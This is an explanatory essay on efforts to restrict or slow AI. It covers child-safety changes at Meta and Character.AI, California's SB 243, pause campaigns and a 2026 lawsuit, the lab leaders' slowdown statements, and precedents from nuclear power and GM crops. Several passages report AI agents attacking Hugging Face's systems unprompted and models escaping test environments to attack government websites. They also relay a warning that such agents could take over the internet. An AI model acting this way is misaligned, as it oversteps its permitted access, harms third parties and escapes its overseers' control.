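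Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with minors after press attention. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after the reporters asked about them. It then retrained its systems to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and five months after the report it suspended teenagers' use of its AI characters.

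The causes of Character.AI's largest change are harder to separate. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors by 25 November and limit them until then, starting at two hours a day. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, parents had testified in the Senate, and the company was facing several lawsuits. It estimated that minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so it presumably lost less by ending these chats than a service aimed at children would have.

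In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. The terms were private, and no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. It is unclear whether fewer children have been harmed since the product changes, because a child who leaves Character.AI may use another chatbot, and the company can only block the young users it identifies.

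These changes still affected the product's technical design as well as who could use it. Character.AI gave teenagers a different model with different limits on its output.

### California's companion chatbot law

State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over repeated conversations, but exempts some, such as customer-service bots.

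Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human. They also need a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. They must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

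The law allows minors to keep using companion chatbots, and some children's groups withdrew their support after late amendments that they thought had weakened it. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations, among other harms. Newsom said the bill might lead to a total ban on minors using the products. Sixteen days later, Character.AI voluntarily announced a ban on open-ended chats for minors, which went much further than the law requires.

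SB 243 may matter more for companies that have had no lawsuits or bad press. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Operators don't have to start sending the state annual reports on crisis referrals until July 2027, so the state has no such figures yet. The law's main weakness is that its rules for children apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor. Factory inspectors in the 1830s struggled to establish children's ages even though they could see the children. New York's rules on companion chatbots, which require reminders and a suicide procedure for users of all ages, took effect before California's, in November 2025.

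### School bans in New York City and Los Angeles

The two largest American school districts went further than the chatbot laws, but only for schoolwork. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (September 2026) that New York City had announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

Both districts had already blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices within weeks of its release in late 2022, and New York City reversed its policy in May 2023. Such a block is easy to check on a school laptop, but it doesn't reach a student's own phone or home computer, and a teacher can't reliably tell from an essay whether AI helped to write it. The 2026 limits will therefore probably change lessons more than homework, though it is too early to tell whether students are using AI less or just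 using it elsewhere.

### Why these campaigns got specific changes

Parents could point to particular children and to long records of what chatbots had written to them. Judges, reporters and legislators could understand this harm more easily than a forecast about society. This evidence also made the companies' products look like the problem, even where the cause of a death was in dispute. Writers, who had no comparable victim, got their terms by striking, which cost the studios money every week.

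Both groups also made their demands of an organization that could meet them. The studios' alliance could sign a contract for nearly all of the largest employers, and Character.AI could change its service for every user at once. Parents also didn't need the company's agreement if a court could order it to pay them.

The demands that succeeded were mostly easy to check. A writer can see from a contract whether the studio is paying for a new screenplay or a rewrite, and a parent can see whether a child's account still allows open-ended chat. A writer has a much harder time finding out whether a particular script was in a model's training data. But the studios and AI companies also had the most to lose from the demand over training, so it might have failed even if compliance had been easy to check.

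## Campaigns to slow or redirect frontier AI, and the use of historical precedents

Some campaigners want to stop or redirect the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. By the autumn of 2026 they had held marches and filed a lawsuit, and the pope had devoted an encyclical to AI. The heads of the largest American AI labs were also calling for slower development, but they gave their own reasons. Many advocates of restraint cite restrictions on nuclear power and genetically modified crops as precedents.

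### Demands for a pause or a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major lab stopped. In October 2025 the institute organised a second statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Senator Bernie Sanders has since pushed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

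The street protests have been small. About two dozen people came to a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco in September 2026, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported from outside OpenAI's headquarters during a nationwide protest in October. A march in London on 21 November drew hundreds of people according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, and about a thousand according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Two weeks later, another march, which the environmental group Extinction Rebellion helped organise, also drew hundreds (Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). By comparison, a rally against nuclear power in New York in September 1979 drew around 200,000.

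Polls show much wider sympathy, though the answers depend on the wording. Pew, Gallup and the Future of Life Institute each surveyed American adults in 2025:

| Poll | What it asked, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
| Gallup | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% speed |
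| Future of Life Institute | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |

None of these questions involved giving up anything people already use. The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI once someone had proved it safe. A campaigning organisation commissioned that poll. All three polls are older than the incidents of 2026, so support for a pause may have grown. But 80% support for safety rules does not mean 80% of people would base their vote on the issue, let alone march.

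### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they quoted the companies' leaders on AI's potential to destroy civilisation and described incidents in which models escaped their test environments and attacked government websites.

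The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court ban unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI) and developing superintelligence. The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, the legal term for an unreasonable interference with public health or comfort.

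The case is harder to dismiss because the companies have themselves warned that their products could cause a catastrophe, so they can't easily call the same fear fanciful. But private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which is hard for a charity suing over a future disaster. California's Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting its resources to deal with a threat. The judge would also have to decide which models count as frontier, and an order would bind only the companies in the suit.

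Public nuisance cases can be very slow. Santa Clara County brought one against lead-paint makers in 2000, other California cities and counties joined, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A judge can grant a temporary order much sooner, but rarely grants one on this scale.

### *Magnifica Humanitas* and *Rerum Novarum*

Pope Leo XIV wants to influence what AI builders aim for. His encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence" (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the Church's first major letter on industrial labour. Soon after his election in 2025, he told the cardinals he had chosen his name partly because AI was bringing another industrial revolution, with new threats to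 human dignity, justice and labour.

In a message to a conference of AI developers in Rome in November 2025, Leo asked them to make moral judgement a basic part of their work and to build systems that reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life. "Every design choice expresses a vision of humanity," he wrote. Ruskin had said something similar about mouldings, but he was appealing to buyers rather than designers. It is hard to say what an engineer should do differently in response to Leo's message, because two companies could both claim to respect human dignity while making opposite decisions about whether a chatbot should act as a friend to a lonely teenager.

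*Rerum Novarum* rejected socialism and defended private property, but it also held that wages must be enough to support a frugal worker, even one who had agreed to less out of desperation. It endorsed workers' associations and asked governments to limit working hours and protect children from factory work.

Many of the laws the pope called for in the encyclical already existed. Britain had appointed factory inspectors in 1833, Germany had introduced accident insurance in 1884, and Kaiser Wilhelm II had held an international conference on labour protection in Berlin in 1890. Catholic reformers had also been active for decades, as the historian Paul Misner describes in *Social Catholicism in Europe* (1991). The encyclical mainly gave these reformers authority. A priest who helped start a union, or a Catholic politician who proposed a limit on hours, could now cite the pope against conservative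 Catholics who called such efforts socialism.

The effects on law took a generation or more. In the United States, the priest John A. Ryan built on *Rerum Novarum* in *A Living Wage* (1906) and helped to draft Minnesota's 1913 minimum wage law, which covered women and children. A federal minimum wage came in 1938, 47 years after the encyclical, and owed much more to the Depression and the New Deal. In the Netherlands, the Catholic politician Piet Aalberse got an eight-hour-day law passed in 1919, but many other European countries adopted the eight-hour day around the same time, after the First World War and the Russian Revolution. Pope Pius XI later credited the encyclical with helping to create a new branch of law, though he was not a neutral judge. The dates suggest that it did more to help Catholics support labour laws than to bring about the laws themselves.

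*Rerum Novarum* also worked through organisations such as Catholic unions and parties with seats in parliament. Catholics who work at AI companies have no comparable organisation, and no lab appears to have tied a change in its models to *Magnifica Humanitas*. *Magnifica Humanitas* did reach people who advise companies. The law firm Faegre Drinker's client briefing *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) covered Leo alongside new state and federal action on AI.

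### Why the labs began to talk about slowing down

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone asking them to. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing down model development. Its statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited as background the attack and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. GPT-6 Astra was out by 11 September, less than four weeks after the announcement.

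In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and a spokesman then said that the company had paused training its most capable models. OpenAI had announced a pause a month earlier, so Florida's request can't have caused it. Legal pressure may still have played some part, because Florida had first sued in June, over harm to children.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree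 on common limits, and that governments then negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours.

Staff had more visible influence on the leaders' agreement than marchers did. A lab can ignore a march more easily than the loss of people who know how its models work. The agreement came shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Altman had raised the idea of a joint pause at a staff meeting after several resignations and public warnings from former researchers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

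Public opinion may have influenced the labs indirectly. Midterm elections were seven weeks away, and members of Congress were asking the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to act on AI. Berkowitz, a reporter, reasonably inferred that supporting a slowdown might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on worse terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the labs to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt.

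Security officials have acted faster than campaigners. Anthropic released a powerful model, Mythos 5, in June 2026, and within about two weeks the law firm Faegre Drinker reported its "federal suspension". Insurers have put much less direct pressure on the labs. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. Such exclusions may make companies more careful about using AI, but they don't stop a lab from training a model.

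When the labs took up the campaigners' demand, they also changed it, much as the firms in Hess's studies redesigned the products that activists had promoted. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that the 2023 proposals had made little sense because models were then too weak to learn much from. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law with five elements, including audits and a speed limit on self-improving AI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected that the company winning the race should not set the pace, however sincere its chief executive.

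### What governments have agreed to

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but a company could keep every promise in the call without delaying a model. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

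President Trump's position has moved back and forth. On 14 September, two days after the lab leaders' statements, he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In October he announced a federal task force on AI. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

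His softer remarks came around the midterm elections, which suggests he was paying some attention to voters, but the remarks did not produce a binding rule. The White House did publish an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says supports steps similar to embedded evaluators.

### Nuclear power outside Denmark

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, listed nuclear power and genetically modified food among technologies that people had slowed despite strong reasons to go ahead. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% in 2024, because other sources grew and many countries stopped adding reactors. The amount it generated in 2024 was still close to a record.

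Countries with strong anti-nuclear movements ended up in very different places:

| Country | Political decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 50.5% voted against nuclear power in 1978 | Never opened its one finished plant |
| Italy | Referendums in 1987 and 2011 | Closed its last reactors in 1990 |
| Germany | Phase-out laws in 2002 and 2011 | Went from about 30% of electricity in the late 1990s to none in April 2023 |
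| Sweden | Referendum in 1980, then a plan to close all reactors by 2010 | Six reactors still supply close to a third of its electricity |
| France | Government expanded nuclear power from 1974 | About two-thirds of its electricity or more |
| United States | No national ban | Just under a fifth of its electricity |

In Austria, the anti-nuclear movement clearly kept the Zwentendorf plant from opening, since there would have been no referendum without the movement. The plant was ready to run when voters rejected it by fewer than 30,000 votes. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some people may have voted against him rather than the reactor.

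The American case is much less clear. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and most of those orders were in trouble before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Growth in electricity demand, which had been about 7% a year, slowed sharply after the oil shock, while interest rates and construction costs rose. Opponents added to the costs by forcing longer reviews, and they stopped some plants. At Shoreham on Long Island, the county and the state refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and a finished reactor that had cost about $6 billion closed without selling power commercially. Local customers paid much of the cost through their bills.

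French opponents of nuclear power were not obviously weaker at first. In 1977, tens of thousands marched on the reactor site at Creys-Malville, where a police grenade killed a protester, but the government kept building. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared France, Sweden, West Germany and the United States in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), and attributed much of the difference to how easily opponents could take part in decisions. American and German opponents could delay plants through courts and licensing hearings, while France's central government and state-owned utility gave French opponents few openings.

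Stopping nuclear power also caused harm. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that Germany's reactor closures after 2011 cost about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that came from deaths caused by air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power. The estimate depends on the value placed on a life and assigns only a small benefit to avoiding an accident, but coal pollution did increase. Danish opponents of nuclear power had faced the same trade-off earlier.

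### Genetically modified crops

Farmers planted 1.7 million hectares of genetically modified (GM) crops in 1996 and about 190 million in 2019, roughly an eighth of the world's cropland. These figures come from ISAAA, a group that promotes the technology. More than 90% of American maize, soybeans and cotton is now GM. If the movement against GM crops aimed to stop them worldwide, it failed.

The campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops largely kept them out of Europe's fields. Protests began when American GM soybeans arrived in 1996, during the mad cow disease scare. British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own brands within about three years, and the European Union approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004. In 2006 the United States, Canada and Argentina won a trade case over the delays, but European farmers still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize,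 almost all of it in Spain and Portugal. In 2015 the EU let each member country ban cultivation, and more than half did so for all or part of their territory.

European farmers also had less to gain. The maize protects against a pest that is worst in the south, which helps to explain why Spain grows it and Poland doesn't. But European resistance went well beyond what farm economics can explain, since countries banned crops that some of their farmers wanted. Even so, Europeans kept buying meat from animals fed on GM crops. The EU imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, mostly genetically modified, to feed its livestock.

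The movement against GM food also influenced what companies put into seeds, which makes it a better precedent for changing technical design than the movement against nuclear power. In 1999 Monsanto promised not to sell seeds engineered to produce sterile plants, after a worldwide campaign against what opponents called "terminator" technology. It withdrew an insect-resistant potato in 2001, when large food companies such as McDonald's would not buy it. In 2004 it shelved its herbicide-resistant wheat, largely because North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. Opponents had made GM food unattractive to shops and exporters, so they didn't need to persuade Monsanto or win a ban.

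Supporters of the crops say that this resistance led to deaths. Golden Rice contains a source of vitamin A, and a lack of that vitamin blinds and kills children in poor countries. Its inventors announced it in 2000, the Philippines approved it for cultivation in 2021, and a court there halted it in 2024. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay, assuming the rice could have been ready by 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover dispute that assumption, pointing out that early versions contained little of the nutrient and later ones yielded poorly in field trials. The opposition probably caused some of the twenty-year delay, but much less than all of it.

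Europe is now loosening its restrictions. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to treat many gene-edited plants, which contain small changes and no foreign genes, much like conventional ones.

### Speed, rivalry, usefulness and copying

People who doubt that these precedents apply to AI have four main arguments, the simplest of which is about speed. The campaign that led Germany to close its last nuclear plants began in the 1970s and took almost fifty years, whereas Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months. If dangerous capabilities arrive within a year or two, a movement that needs a generation will be too late.

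Restraint has sometimes come much faster. In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. Researchers around the world complied, and American guidelines replaced the pause in 1976. The public had hardly heard of the work when the pause began, so the example is more encouraging for AI lab staff who want to slow development than for marchers. A small group of experts could stop the experiments because they did most of the research, knew one another and had little money at stake. A small group also controls frontier AI, but it has hundreds of billions of dollars invested.

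Rivalry between countries is a stronger objection to slowing AI. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Austria, by contrast, lost little by giving up a nuclear reactor, and no enemy gained from it. Restraint has a worse record with military technology. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, even though the United States had given up its own.

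The best evidence that public pressure can restrain military rivals is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere at the height of the Cold War. Public alarm about radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth had helped persuade governments to negotiate, as had the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty worked because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. But it left both sides free to keep developing weapons, and it did not slow the arms race much, since they went on to test more bombs underground than they ever had in the open air. A limit on training AI would have to restrict development itself, and would need a way to check data centers from outside or by inspection.

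AI's general usefulness may be the hardest problem for campaigners. A country without reactors can burn gas, and a European farmer can plant ordinary maize instead of genetically modified maize. Threshing machines stayed out of use longest where they had barely been profitable. AI can do part of almost any office job, so a country that gave it up would lose a little in every industry, and Amodei argues that patients would also lose cures. No movement has kept a technology as broadly useful as electricity out of a rich country for long.

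Most pause campaigners want to stop the development of more powerful models, which would leave people with the ones they already use. Bans on one line of development within a broad technology are much more common than bans on the whole technology. For example, scientists went on using genetic engineering after dozens of countries had banned human reproductive cloning. But cloning a person would have made little money, while AI companies expect to earn most of their future profits from the next models. The cloning bans show that such a ban can be written, but they are weaker evidence about whether it would hold.

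A ban on an AI model is hard to enforce once its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are on the internet, because anyone can copy and run it. Seeds can also be copied, and Brazil's experience with genetically modified (GM) soybeans suggests how such a ban might fare. A court blocked the soybeans in 1998, but farmers in the south smuggled seed from Argentina and saved some of each harvest to replant. By 2003 so much of the southern crop was GM that the government legalised its sale, at first for one season at a time. Europe had no smuggling on that scale, mainly because farmers there had less to gain and might not have found a buyer.

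The Brazilian case is a good argument against trying to recall a model after its release, but it is less relevant to stopping the next one. Farmers could grow new seed from old seed, but a lab that wants a better frontier model needs a very large number of advanced chips, which require buildings and power that are hard to hide. That makes training easier to police than planting soybeans, at least until smaller computers can do the same work.

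### Who has the power to choose

Some economists think these features of the technology matter less than who decides how it is used. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new machines don't automatically raise wages. In Britain, they write, most workers gained little from the first decades of industrialisation. Wages rose later, when new industries needed more workers, and unions and wider voting rights gave those workers a larger share of the gains. They want to redirect AI towards helping people do their jobs, through stronger unions, reform of tax rules that now favour machines over workers, and public money for more useful kinds of AI. They cite renewable energy as evidence that campaigners and governments can change the direction of a technology.

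In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Carl Benedikt Frey argues that governments before the Industrial Revolution often blocked machines that replaced workers because they feared unrest. Britain's government began to support such machines when merchants gained influence and when falling behind foreign rivals began to look more dangerous than riots at home. Frey warns that workers who lose their jobs to AI may use their votes to stop it, an option the Luddites didn't have.

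His account can support either side of the argument about AI. Voters today have more power than the croppers had, but the main reason Trump gives for resisting regulation is the fear of foreign rivals, which also turned the British government against machine breakers.

Kitschelt compared institutions that already existed when the protests began, which avoids the circular reasoning of inferring who had power from who won. By his measure, opponents of AI in the United States should do fairly well at causing delay, because they can try fifty state governments as well as the courts. Besides Florida, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, seeking financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models share human values. The federal government is trying to limit some of these options, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department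 to challenge state AI laws in court.

Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026 and have stressed the need to regulate AI, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Any bill they pass will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
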